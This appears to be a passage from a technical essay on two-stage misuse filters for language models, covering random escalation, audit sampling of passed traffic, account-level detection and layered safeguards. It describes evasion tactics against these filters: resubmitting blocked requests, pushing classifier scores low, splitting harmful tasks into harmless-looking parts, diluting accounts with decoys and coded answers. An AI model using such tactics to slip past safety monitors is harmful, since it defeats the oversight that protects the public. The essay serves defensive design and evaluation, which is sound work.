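This effect is probably weaker for misuse filters, because someone whose prompt gets a high score can rewrite it, while a passenger who learns that his risk rating is high can't easily change it. But testing a misuse filter carries a different risk, because a useful test usually has to include the harmful request. Chakrabarti and Strauss made a similar point about searches for explosives, which terrorists can't easily test because they have to bring explosives. With random escalation, even a version of the prompt that the first stage would pass might be flagged during testing.

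Martonosi and Barnett's model also contains the basic formula for random escalation. For a terrorist whom the system rates low-risk, the chance of success is

(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + r(1 − p₂)

where r is the share of low-risk passengers searched at random, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that basic screening and a closer search detect the weapon. Setting p₁ to zero gives 1 − rp₂, which is 1 − ρq in the notation used here. If p₁ equals p₂, the random share makes no difference. However often a system searches at random, it gains nothing unless the closer search detects more than the basic one.

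### A uniform rate or one that rises with the score?

A developer could use the same sampling rate ρ for every exchange below the threshold, or a higher rate for scores closer to it. The better choice depends on how well attackers can control the score.

Suppose the developer can escalate 1% of low-scoring traffic at random. A uniform rule escalates 1% at every score. A rising rule might escalate 0.2% of the lower-scoring half and 1.8% of the upper half, for the same total. With q at 0.9, the chances of at least one detection in 100 attempts are as follows.

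| Where the attacks score | Uniform rule | Rising rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 60% | 16% |
| Upper half | 60% | 80% |

The rising rule catches more attacks if most missed attacks score just below the threshold and nobody is trying to lower the scores. An attacker who can reliably get very low scores would prefer the rising rule.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual way to plan for such an attacker. The defender chooses a randomised strategy, assuming that the attacker will observe it and respond as well as possible. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this approach. If a filter's attacker could choose any score, they would pick the one with the lowest chance of detection, ρq. The developer's best response is to make ρq equal at every score. This means a uniform ρ if q is the same everywhere, but a higher ρ for the lowest-scoring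 traffic if the second stage does worse on attacks there.

Models of airport screening often give the attacker less control. In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the attacker chooses a flight, but chance determines his risk level. Searching high-risk passengers more often then makes sense, because he can't choose to be low-risk. People attacking a misuse filter have partial control over their score, since they can work on lowering it but usually can't see it. This favours sending at least a fixed share of low-scoring traffic to the second stage, whatever its exact score, and using any remaining capacity for scores near the threshold.

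The minimum ρ also has to hold when the second stage is busy. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an attacker who arrives at the airport when screeners are busy with many low-risk passengers. If a filter cut its random escalation whenever traffic was heavy, an attacker could wait for a busy period or create one. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes adapting screening to each arrival while keeping a fixed limit on the risk of failing to screen a threat. A minimum ρ would do something similar for a filter.

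### What inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied limited inspections since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. They model them as games in which an inspector can't check everything and the inspected party may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses from disarmament to auditing and environmental protection.

In the version that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can break the rules at most once per period, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation. Suppose one inspection and n periods remain, where n is at least 2. The inspector should then inspect in the current period with probability

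1 / (n + b)

where b is the penalty for being caught, as a multiple of the gain from an undetected violation. If b is 1, the probability is 1/11 with ten periods left and rises to 1/3 with two left. A fixed schedule would be worse, because the other side could learn it and break the rules in the remaining periods.

The best inspection rate doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded or how much the violator gained from them, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about the violations he missed. This is useful for a misuse filter because its developer usually doesn't know which of the exchanges the filter let through were harmful.

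Von Stengel also finds that the inspector does better by committing to the randomised schedule in advance, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A developer might similarly deter some misuse by announcing that it escalates low-scoring traffic at random. But the inspector in the game has two advantages over a developer, since an inspection during a violation always detects it (q = 1) and nobody who is caught can return under another name.

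### Unpredictable draws and repeated requests

Random escalation works only if attackers can't tell which exchanges the system will choose. If it escalated every hundredth exchange, or used a known rule based on the text of the prompt, they could learn to avoid the second stage. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a real case in which experts had warned that a boarding pass's bar code contained readable information about whether its holder would get a full or limited check. The article suggests rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint instead. A filter can do the equivalent by making a secret random draw after the request arrives.

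It should also be hard for an attacker to tell whether a request was escalated. If a delay reveals the escalation and the attacker then gets an answer, they know that both classifiers accepted the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss likewise advised making it less obvious which passengers had been selected.

An attacker can resubmit a blocked request until it gets through, even if the random draw is perfectly unpredictable. With ρ at 10% and q at 0.9, the system blocks a low-scoring attack twice in a row only 0.81% of the time. A classifier that gives varying verdicts on repeated calls has the same problem. Kramár and colleagues mention resubmission as a reason to avoid randomised policies in misuse filters.

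How much resubmission matters depends on whether random escalation adds to the existing second-stage checks or replaces some of them. If the developer leaves the threshold unchanged, every exchange gets at least as much scrutiny as before. Resubmitting a blocked request can only get the attacker the answer that a system without random escalation would have given the first time, and each attempt is another chance to be caught. But if the developer raises the threshold to offset the added second-stage traffic, some exchanges that always went to the second stage will now go only occasionally, and attackers can resubmit those requests until one isn't escalated.

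One remedy is to base the draw on a secret function of the account and the text, so that an identical request always gets the same result. However, a small change to the wording would produce a new draw, and an attacker could safely repeat any request that had passed once. Escalating everything from an account after a flag avoids both problems until the attacker changes accounts.

### How threshold randomisation differs

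Kramár and colleagues made their point about resubmission while discussing threshold randomisation, a way to reach a chosen balance of compute and accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair of thresholds sends 2% of prompts to the language model and has an error of 2.6%, while another sends 8% and has an error of 2.2%. If a fair coin toss decides which pair to use for each prompt, the filter sends 5% of prompts on average and has an error of 2.4%. Biasing the coin can give any other point on the straight line between the two pairs' results.

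Sending a random share of low-scoring traffic to the second stage is useful when the budget falls between those required by two good settings. It can't lower the error below that of the better setting, so Kramár and colleagues needed no randomness at their lowest-error setting.

Threshold randomisation also doesn't generally address confident misses, because a prompt that scores below the lower threshold in both settings never reaches the language model. It is equivalent to random escalation only if one of the settings sends every prompt to the language model. Threshold randomisation would include such a setting only if it improved the balance between compute and average error on the available data. Random escalation instead uses extra compute to examine attacks that may be missing from those data.

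### Why the second stage needs its own verdict

Sending an exchange to the second stage achieves little if its low first-stage score can still decide the outcome. Under Anthropic's weighted formula, a very low probe score can outweigh a second-stage score that rates the exchange as very probably harmful. The effective q for randomly escalated exchanges could therefore be close to zero even with an excellent second-stage classifier.

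The simplest solution is to judge randomly escalated exchanges by the second stage's score alone. This discards useful information about ordinary traffic, where a low probe score indicates that harm is less likely. But random escalation is meant to catch attacks that produce low probe scores, and the score is misleading for those attacks.

Random escalation would add a modest number of refusals. Suppose the second stage, used alone, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. With ρ at 1%, random escalation would add refusals on about 0.001% of all traffic. Anthropic's whole system flagged 0.05% in its trial, so this would be an increase of about 2%. With ρ at 10%, refusals would rise by about 19%, and the developer might want a stricter threshold for these exchanges, which would lower q.

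## What can auditing a sample of passed traffic show?

Audit sampling happens after the user gets an answer, which leaves time for a slower and more capable classifier, or for a person. Random escalation needs a fast second check because it has to finish before the answer is delivered. An audit can estimate how many harmful exchanges the first stage passes, but it can't take back a harmful answer.

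The developer randomly samples the exchanges that the first stage passed, and the auditor labels each one harmful or harmless. Multiplying the harmful share of the sample by the number of passed exchanges estimates how many harmful exchanges the first stage missed. If 2 exchanges in a sample of 10,000 are harmful and the first stage passed 9.45 million that day, the estimate is 1,890. The developer can then retrain the first stage on the misses found in the sample or lower its escalation threshold.

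### The elusion test

Lawyers audit discarded documents this way. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. It uses keywords or a trained classifier to decide which ones people will read. The documents left out are called the null set. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample.

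In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the American magistrate judge Iain Johnston ordered such a test. The parties had agreed to search by keyword. The defendants objected that sampling the null set, the documents the search did not return, would be expensive, but gave no evidence of the cost. Johnston held that the search would certainly miss some relevant documents, and that a random sample was a reasonable way to find out how many.

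A useless search can have a low elusion rate when relevant documents are rare. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the example of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant. A search that finds none of them has an elusion of 1%. Misuse is much rarer. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a first stage that passes everything has an elusion of 0.001%. The developer therefore needs to convert the rate into a number of missed exchanges and compare it with the number caught.

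A developer also can't infer a low miss rate from the fact that most blocked exchanges were harmful. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average, even though 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

### What a clean audit rules out

Many audits of a good filter will find nothing. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after such a result. If a share p of passed exchanges is harmful, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

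p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. They advise using it when n is above 30.

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and escalates 5.5% of them, the rate of Anthropic's production probe. The first stage then passes 9.45 million. If the developer audits 10,000 of these and finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is 0.03%. That would be about 2,800 harmful exchanges a day. If the cascade caught 900 harmful exchanges that day, its recall could be anywhere from 24% to 100%.

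The court's standard would be looser still. Johnston accepted a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, or about 2,400 documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that this margin is 2% of the whole population, not 2% of the relevant documents, so here it would be 189,000 exchanges. Applying the rule of three to 2,400 clean audits gives a tighter bound, but it is still about 11,800 exchanges a day.

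The developer can also choose what share of passed traffic to audit based on the number of harmful exchanges it wants to be able to notice. If the first stage passes k harmful exchanges and the developer audits a share f of passed traffic, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The table shows the share needed for a 95% chance.

| Harmful exchanges passed in a day | Share of passed traffic to audit | Audits that day |
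|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,450,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 279,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 28,300 |

Noticing ten harmful exchanges would require auditing more than four times as many exchanges as the first stage escalates to the second. Auditing 10,000 exchanges with the second-stage classifier would add less than 2% to its work. Audits can therefore detect a widely used jailbreak with little extra work, but they will usually miss a single careful attacker.

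Pooling audits over time helps if the rate of harm is steady. If no harm is found in 10,000 audits a day for 30 days, the bound falls to about 95 harmful exchanges a day. But an attack that began on the last day would barely affect the pooled sample, so the bound describes the month's average, not the filter's current state.

A developer that already escalates low-scoring traffic at random gets an audit sample without extra work. Escalating 1% of that traffic gives 94,500 second-stage verdicts a day. If the second stage flags none of a day's sample, the upper bound is 300 harmful exchanges in that day's low-scoring traffic, provided that the second stage detects harm in the exchanges it examines.

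### Sampling some traffic more heavily

In a simple random sample, nearly all of the audited conversations are ordinary. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and draws from some more heavily than others. The developer might favour exchanges that score just below the escalation threshold, are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, or come from new accounts.

The estimate then has to correct for the unequal sampling rates, so each harmful exchange in the sample counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection. An exchange with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50, since on average 49 others like it went unexamined. These inverse-probability weights make the estimate unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples.

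Suppose 450,000 of the 9.45 million passed exchanges score just below the threshold and the other 9 million score lower. The developer audits 9,000 exchanges from the upper group and finds 18 harmful ones, and audits 1,000 from the lower group and finds none.

| Group | Passed | Audited | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 450,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 18 | 900 |
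| Lower scores | 9,000,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, finding 18 harmful exchanges in 10,000 audits would give an estimate of about 17,000, which is 19 times the weighted estimate of 900. The audits found no harmful exchanges in the lower group, but only 1,000 of them covered that group, so it could still contain up to 27,000. Spreading all 10,000 audits evenly across the passed traffic would have reduced that bound to about 2,800.

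Like random escalation weighted towards the threshold, stratified auditing benefits an attacker who can reliably get very low scores. If they send 100 harmful requests that all score in the lower group, the developer has a 1.1% chance of auditing at least one, compared with 10% under even sampling. If the requests all score just below the threshold, the stratified audit has an 87% chance of including at least one.

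Weighting can't correct for a stratum that the developer never samples, because an exchange with no chance of selection has no defined weight. As with random escalation, a sensible compromise is to sample at a fixed minimum rate at every score. If the developer drew half of the audits (5,000) evenly from all passed traffic and found no harmful exchanges in the lower group, those audits alone would put an upper bound of about 5,700 on the number of harmful exchanges in that group.

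Novelty is a less obvious target for attackers than a low score, but it is an unreliable signal. In the web-security study, distance from the training data improved detection of only one held-out attack family. Sampling by account can guarantee that the audit includes at least one exchange from every new account, whereas a simple random sample consists mostly of exchanges from heavy users.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

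The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful exchange it examines. If it recognises only a fraction a of the harmful exchanges that the first stage passes, the upper bound becomes 3/(a·n). With 10,000 clean audits and a = 10%, the bound rises from 2,800 to 28,000 harmful exchanges a day. If the auditor never recognises a particular attack, no number of audits will reveal it.

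The second stage is a convenient auditor, but it can't detect attacks that defeat both stages. An auditor that works differently from the first stage is less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separately trained classifiers pick up partly different signals, so a text classifier should be a better auditor for a probe than another probe. The developer can estimate a by mixing known attacks into the sample, although the estimate may not hold for new attacks.

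False alarms can also distort the estimate. An auditor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges will produce about ten false flags in 10,000 daily audits. If the first stage passes 100 harmful exchanges a day, the sample will contain one of them only about every tenth day. Treating every flag as a miss would therefore inflate the estimate about a hundredfold. A person can easily check ten exchanges a day, but may not be able to settle every case. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams review the same documents, each team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents the other marks as relevant. They suggest a majority vote of three reviewers, which they say is rare in practice.

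Reviewers' judgments also shift when they know where a document came from. A person who knows that the first stage passed an exchange may expect it to be harmless. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend shuffling documents from every group together for a blind review. Their usual sample has 400 documents that the process identified as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The matching groups in a cascade are exchanges the second stage flagged, exchanges it cleared and exchanges the first stage passed.

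*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. Sampling all three groups avoids this error. Suppose the second stage correctly flags 900 harmful exchanges and an audit of passed traffic estimates 100 misses. The cascade's recall appears to be 90%. If the second stage also wrongly cleared 200 harmful exchanges, the true figure is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%.

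### What to do with a missed exchange

The right response to a missed exchange depends on its score. If the score fell just below the threshold, the developer can lower the threshold a little and escalate more traffic. But some missed exchanges may score lower than most harmless conversations. A threshold low enough to catch them would send most traffic to the second stage, so retraining is the better remedy. In the web-security study, for example, including path traversal attacks in ModernBERT's training data removed nearly all of its misses of those attacks.

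A confirmed miss can also help find others. Grossman and Cormack advise checking whether missed documents belong to an identifiable class and, if so, running extra searches of the null set for similar ones. They note that a review can have high recall and still be deficient if it leaves out a small but important class. A misuse developer can likewise search stored traffic for exchanges that resemble the miss. Exchanges found this way are useful for training, but they don't belong in the random-sample estimate because they weren't selected at random. Measuring the retrained filter requires a fresh sample.

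An audit can also stop misuse that is already under way. If a project needs hundreds of answers, closing the account after the twentieth keeps the user from getting most of them.

### Misuse that no single exchange reveals

Auditing every passed exchange would still miss some misuse, because an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that are each harmless when read alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. A request to draft a cover letter or answer an interview question is ordinary by itself.

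The researchers built a test from 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. A weak model without safeguards broke each question into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time, mainly because it refused. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller.

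Brown and colleagues then measured how well classifiers could detect the parts of split questions. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

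Linking requests by account helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose an account sends 20 requests, each 1.5 times as common among attackers as among ordinary users. If the requests are independent, together they multiply the odds of misuse by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. An attacker can dilute this evidence with harmless requests. If 200 decoys are each 0.95 times as common among attackers, they multiply the odds by about 0.000035, so the account looks safer than average overall.

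Brown and colleagues' simplest account-level defence examined only a user's most recent requests. Dilution defeated it, because enough harmless requests pushed the earlier suspicious ones out of the set being examined. Their improved version stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the specially trained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the benefit depended on a judge that could reason about the prompts as a group.

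This defence also has a first-stage filter, a prompt-level classifier that chooses which 30 of a user's prompts the judge will read. It picks the 30 highest-scoring prompts, whatever their absolute scores, so an attacker can keep a harmful request from the judge only by sending at least 30 others that score higher. Large numbers of decoys still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. With one attacker in 100,000 accounts, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,000 false accusations for each attacker.

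The simulated users were built from questions in two test collections, so the results don't predict error rates on real accounts. The harmless prompts were about the same sciences as the harmful ones, which makes the test harder than ordinary traffic would be. The judges were weaker than the models a developer could use now.

Auditing randomly chosen accounts in full is less likely to catch a given attacker than auditing the same share of individual exchanges. If an attacker sends 100 requests, a developer who audits 0.1% of all exchanges has about a 10% chance of drawing at least one of them. Auditing 0.1% of accounts gives only a 0.1% chance of choosing that attacker, though the developer would then see the whole pattern. It makes more sense to run an automated check on every account and fully review only those it flags.

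Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that this costs money and takes effort, especially if the developer verifies identities or payments, and that switching between accounts may look unusual. They cite Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign in which a group divided its intrusions into requests that each seemed plausible. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts, which suggests that enforcement by account can work, but Anthropic doesn't say in the report how the group had divided its activity among them.

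### Privacy and retention

Nearly everyone whose conversation an audit examines is innocent. If one passed exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain no misuse. If a classifier screens the sample first, people see fewer conversations, but no person checks the exchanges it wrongly labels harmless. Having people also review a small random sample would let them check some of these exchanges, with some loss of privacy.

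*Clio* (2024) describes one set of compromises in Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The system groups conversations into clusters and collects summaries instead of full conversations. Anthropic also limits staff access and how long it keeps data. When the paper appeared, Anthropic took no automatic enforcement action based on clusters alone, because a suspicious cluster can include innocent users. Summaries are better for studying broad patterns than for audits, because if the model that writes a summary misses a disguised request, the auditor will miss it too.

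Account-level review requires keeping data for longer than a one-off audit does. An attacker who spaces requests over three months will escape a developer who deletes conversations after one month. Storing only the 30 most incriminating-looking prompts per account reduces the amount of data, but a leak of those prompts could be especially harmful to innocent users.

Deletion also prevents the developer from searching old traffic for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack. If the developer has promised some customers that it won't store or read their conversations, an audit of other customers' conversations can't show how much misuse the first stage passes in the unaudited ones. A developer reporting an estimate should therefore state which traffic it covers as well as the sample size. A January 2023 court order, described in a later opinion on FindLaw, similarly required the company Deal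 Genius to disclose the sizes of its null set and its sample.

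## Do overlapping stages close the gap?

Overlapping stages can narrow the gap if one screen catches attacks that another misses. They can't close it, because an attacker may still find a request that gets past every screen. Random escalation and audits recheck a small share of what the first stage passes, whereas overlapping stages reduce the number of harmful exchanges that pass.

Developers can overlap the stages in four ways, each of which addresses a different failure of a single gate.

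| Arrangement | Failure of a single gate that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Several gates, any of which can escalate | One classifier confidently misses an attack that another would flag |
| One gate on averaged scores | A noisy score leaves a harmful exchange just below the threshold |
| Screens on the prompt and on the growing answer | The prompt looks harmless until the model answers it |
| Escalation that lasts for the rest of the conversation | The gate flags one turn of a harmful conversation but passes the others |

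OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra uses the first arrangement, since any of its topical classifiers can escalate a message.

### Two gates on one benign budget

Suppose two gates each have a recall of 0.8 and either can escalate. An attack passes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks pass (0.2 × 0.2), so the pair's recall is 0.96. If they miss the same attacks, the pair's recall is still 0.8.

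The pair also escalates more harmless traffic. If each gate independently flags 5% of it, together they flag 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, each gate can flag only about 2.5%, which requires a stricter threshold. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a gate with a recall of 0.8 when it flags 5% of harmless traffic drops to 0.70 when it flags 2.5%. The pair's recall is then 0.91 if the misses are independent and 0.70 if they are identical. The pair catches fewer attacks than a single gate that flags 5% if the second gate misses more than about two thirds of the attacks that the first one misses.

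In the web-security study, making two models share a false-alarm budget cancelled most of the gain from combining them, and no pair significantly outperformed its better model. Less of the gain is lost when two gates raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, because their thresholds then need less tightening. The ideal second gate would share the first one's false alarms but not its misses, though similar classifiers tend to share both.

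*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measured how much combining guards helps when any one of them can reject a request. The last column of the table shows the miss rate we would expect if the guards' misses were independent, calculated by multiplying their individual miss rates. Comparing this with the measured figures is rough because those figures are averages over five attacks.

| Guards combined | Measured cut in attack success | Cut if misses were independent |
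|---|---|---|
| Two on the prompt | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Three on the prompt | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Two on the exchange | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Four on the exchange | 87.6% | 97.3% |

Going from two exchange guards to four stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that still got through with two. If the guards' misses had been independent, it would have stopped almost three quarters. The attacks were chosen for their success against models without guards, so nobody had adapted them to the combinations.

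### Averaging two scores

A gate can also average two classifiers' scores and apply one threshold to the result. But an attacker who can push one score very low can lower the average too.

The next table extends the bell-curve example. Each arrangement escalates 5% of harmless traffic, and the two classifiers' errors are independent.

| First stage | Recall, no attack | Attack lowers one score by 4 | Attack lowers both scores by 4 |
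|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, the one under attack | 80% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Either of two gates can escalate | 91% | 70% | Under 0.1% |
| One gate on the average score | 97% | 17% | Under 0.1% |

Averaging the two scores works best when nobody is targeting the classifiers, but letting either classifier escalate on its own works much better when one of them confidently misses misuse. Neither method helps if an attack lowers both scores. If the two scores always rose and fell together, averaging would leave recall at 80% even without an attack.

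### Anthropic's evidence for a probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging on the same roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges they had used to test a probe alone. They combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a text classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. They also combined that text classifier with another about a third of its size. Every system had the same 0.1% refusal rate as before.

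Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either one alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped less, although it takes more compute. The researchers attribute this to the probe agreeing less with the larger text classifier than the smaller text classifier does. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious.

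The probe learned from about a quarter of the same data, with labels from another text classifier, so the difference in training data was small. It therefore probably makes different errors because it reads activations and is much simpler.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges that they used to measure attack success, which makes the averages look better than they should. The effect is probably small for the average of the probe and text classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

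They also tried a cascade that ran the text classifier only when the probe's score was high enough, and then averaged the two scores. On these exchanges it did better than the text classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. But in this cascade, as in the production system, the scores are averaged only after the probe has escalated an exchange. Using the average to decide which exchanges to escalate would require running both classifiers on all traffic.

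### Why the low correlation may not last

The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed collection, so nobody could revise an attack to fool both classifiers. If each classifier missed 5% of the collection (an invented figure) and their misses were independent, about 18 exchanges would get past both. That is an excellent average, but an attacker needs only one attack that both classifiers miss, and can reuse it. A low correlation means that such attacks are rare in the collection, but we can't infer from it how long a determined person would take to find one.

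How the red-teamers produced the exchanges could also affect the correlation. Anthropic's earlier filters used text classifiers. If the red-teamers were attacking those filters, their successful attempts would tend to exploit weaknesses that text classifiers share, and few would exploit a probe's weaknesses. The text classifiers would then look more alike, and the probe more different, than if the red-teamers had attacked both kinds of filter. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues also warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

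An older experiment with images shows that a fixed test can mislead. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of maliciously altered photographs and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Attacks built against one detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so the combination would have looked strong if tested on these attacks alone. But attacks built against all three detectors together still succeeded. The average distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and people still couldn't see the alterations.

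He and colleagues also attacked a defence whose designers had chosen its two parts to cover each other's weaknesses. Fooling the combination took less distortion than fooling one of the parts alone, an average of 0.60 compared with 0.95 on the same photographs.

The attacker in the experiment knew everything about the networks and could calculate how each pixel affected every detector. Someone attacking a misuse filter usually sees only answers, refusals and delays, so lowering two hidden scores at once should be much harder. The experiment shows that combining weak detectors with different errors doesn't necessarily produce a strong defense, but we can infer little from it about how much extra work a second gate would create for an attacker with so little information.

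### Combined safeguards under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a more recent test on a language model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and let any one of them block a request. They then ran automated searches that took account of the safeguards in place, first against each safeguard alone and then against combinations. The table gives the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

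| Safeguards | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear probes at different layers | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Two filters on surface features of the text | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| A probe and a system prompt that encourages refusals | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| A text statistic and a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
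| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member. Six safeguards together beat the best single one by about 7 percentage points, less than the 17 predicted from separate tests. That prediction counts a request as blocked if any safeguard stopped the attack built against that safeguard, but a real attacker needs only one version that gets past them all.

The two probes could add little to each other's coverage because both failed completely under attack. The stronger one blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of 300 attacked versions. The likelihood filter, which flags improbable text, blocked every request in one fixed attack but none from the adaptive search. Combining two filters doesn't help against an attack that neither catches, even if they work very differently.

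The guard model, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, provided nearly all the protection in the full set. It let through 3% of attempts from the first search but 19% from a second kind of search that made about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer who had tested it only against the first search would have greatly overestimated its strength.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that correlated misses aren't always a sign of a shared blind spot. In two independent runs of the same search against the unprotected model, success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of the agreement arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. This matters less for Anthropic's comparison, which depends only on the difference between the correlations of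 two pairs that scored the same exchanges.

Stacking the safeguards led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Of 100 such prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, but the full set refused 83. Some safeguards altered the prompt or its context, which changed how the model and the other safeguards responded. Gates that only score traffic wouldn't interfere with each other in this way.

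The model and the probes were much smaller than those in commercial filters, and the searches could check requests against the safeguards' decisions many times. But the results agree with Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, which included a cascade of a probe and a language model. They write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

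Anthropic's older filters overlapped in another way, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers got past the prompt classifier by spreading a harmful request across a prompt, and past the answer classifier by getting the model to give coded answers.

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting it together, and coded wording is easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the code. The system can reuse its processing of the prompt for each new batch, which limits the compute needed for the repeated checks.

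The single exchange classifier had a lower observed rate of serious vulnerabilities than the older filters and refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%. But the older answer classifier was a smaller model, whereas the exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model for the answers too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model rather than from reading prompts and answers together. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could also keep a separate answer classifier, but they didn't test that combination.

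Following the whole exchange matters most at the first stage of a cascade. A gate that reads only the prompt has one chance to escalate, while a gate that also reads the answer as it is written gets another chance with each part. To get past the second kind, an attacker has to keep the score low throughout and still get a useful answer. Harmless exchanges also get more chances to be escalated by mistake, so the score needed to escalate has to be higher than it would be for a single reading.

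*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* provides some evidence on splitting guards between the prompt and the exchange. Two guards on each cut attack success by 94.6%, compared with 87.6% for four on the exchange. But three guards on the prompt cut it by 94.2%, so the choice of guards mattered as well as their position.

The split set also had a higher false-alarm rate than a smaller combination of two prompt guards. The study compared them on two newer models, using 250 harmless prompts written to look risky.

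| Guarded model | Guards | Cut in attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two on the prompt | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two on the prompt, two on the exchange | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two on the prompt | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two on the prompt, two on the exchange | 96.1% | 7.2% |

The extra guards were worth adding on the Gemini model but not on GPT-5.4-mini. If they were used as gates, they would send the harmless prompts they flag to the second stage instead of refusing them, so a developer could tolerate more false positives.

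### Keeping a conversation under the second stage

A developer can also make escalation persist, so that once the first stage flags any turn, the second stage examines every later turn of that conversation. Anthropic's description of its production system includes no such rule, so the argument for it is based on arithmetic.

Suppose an attacker has a ten-turn conversation in which every turn is harmful, and the gate has an independent 30% chance of escalating each one. Without the rule, the second stage examines 30% of the turns on average. With the rule, it examines 77% on average, and its chance of examining a given turn rises to 83% by the fifth turn and 97% by the tenth. The rule works well against attacks whose purpose emerges over several messages, because once the gate escalates one turn, the second stage examines every later turn too.

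Overlapping stages do little against an attack that the first stage confidently misses every time. If the chance of escalation is 0.1% per turn, the second stage examines only about 0.5% of turns. An attacker who suspects an escalation can also start a new conversation, unless escalation applies to the whole account.

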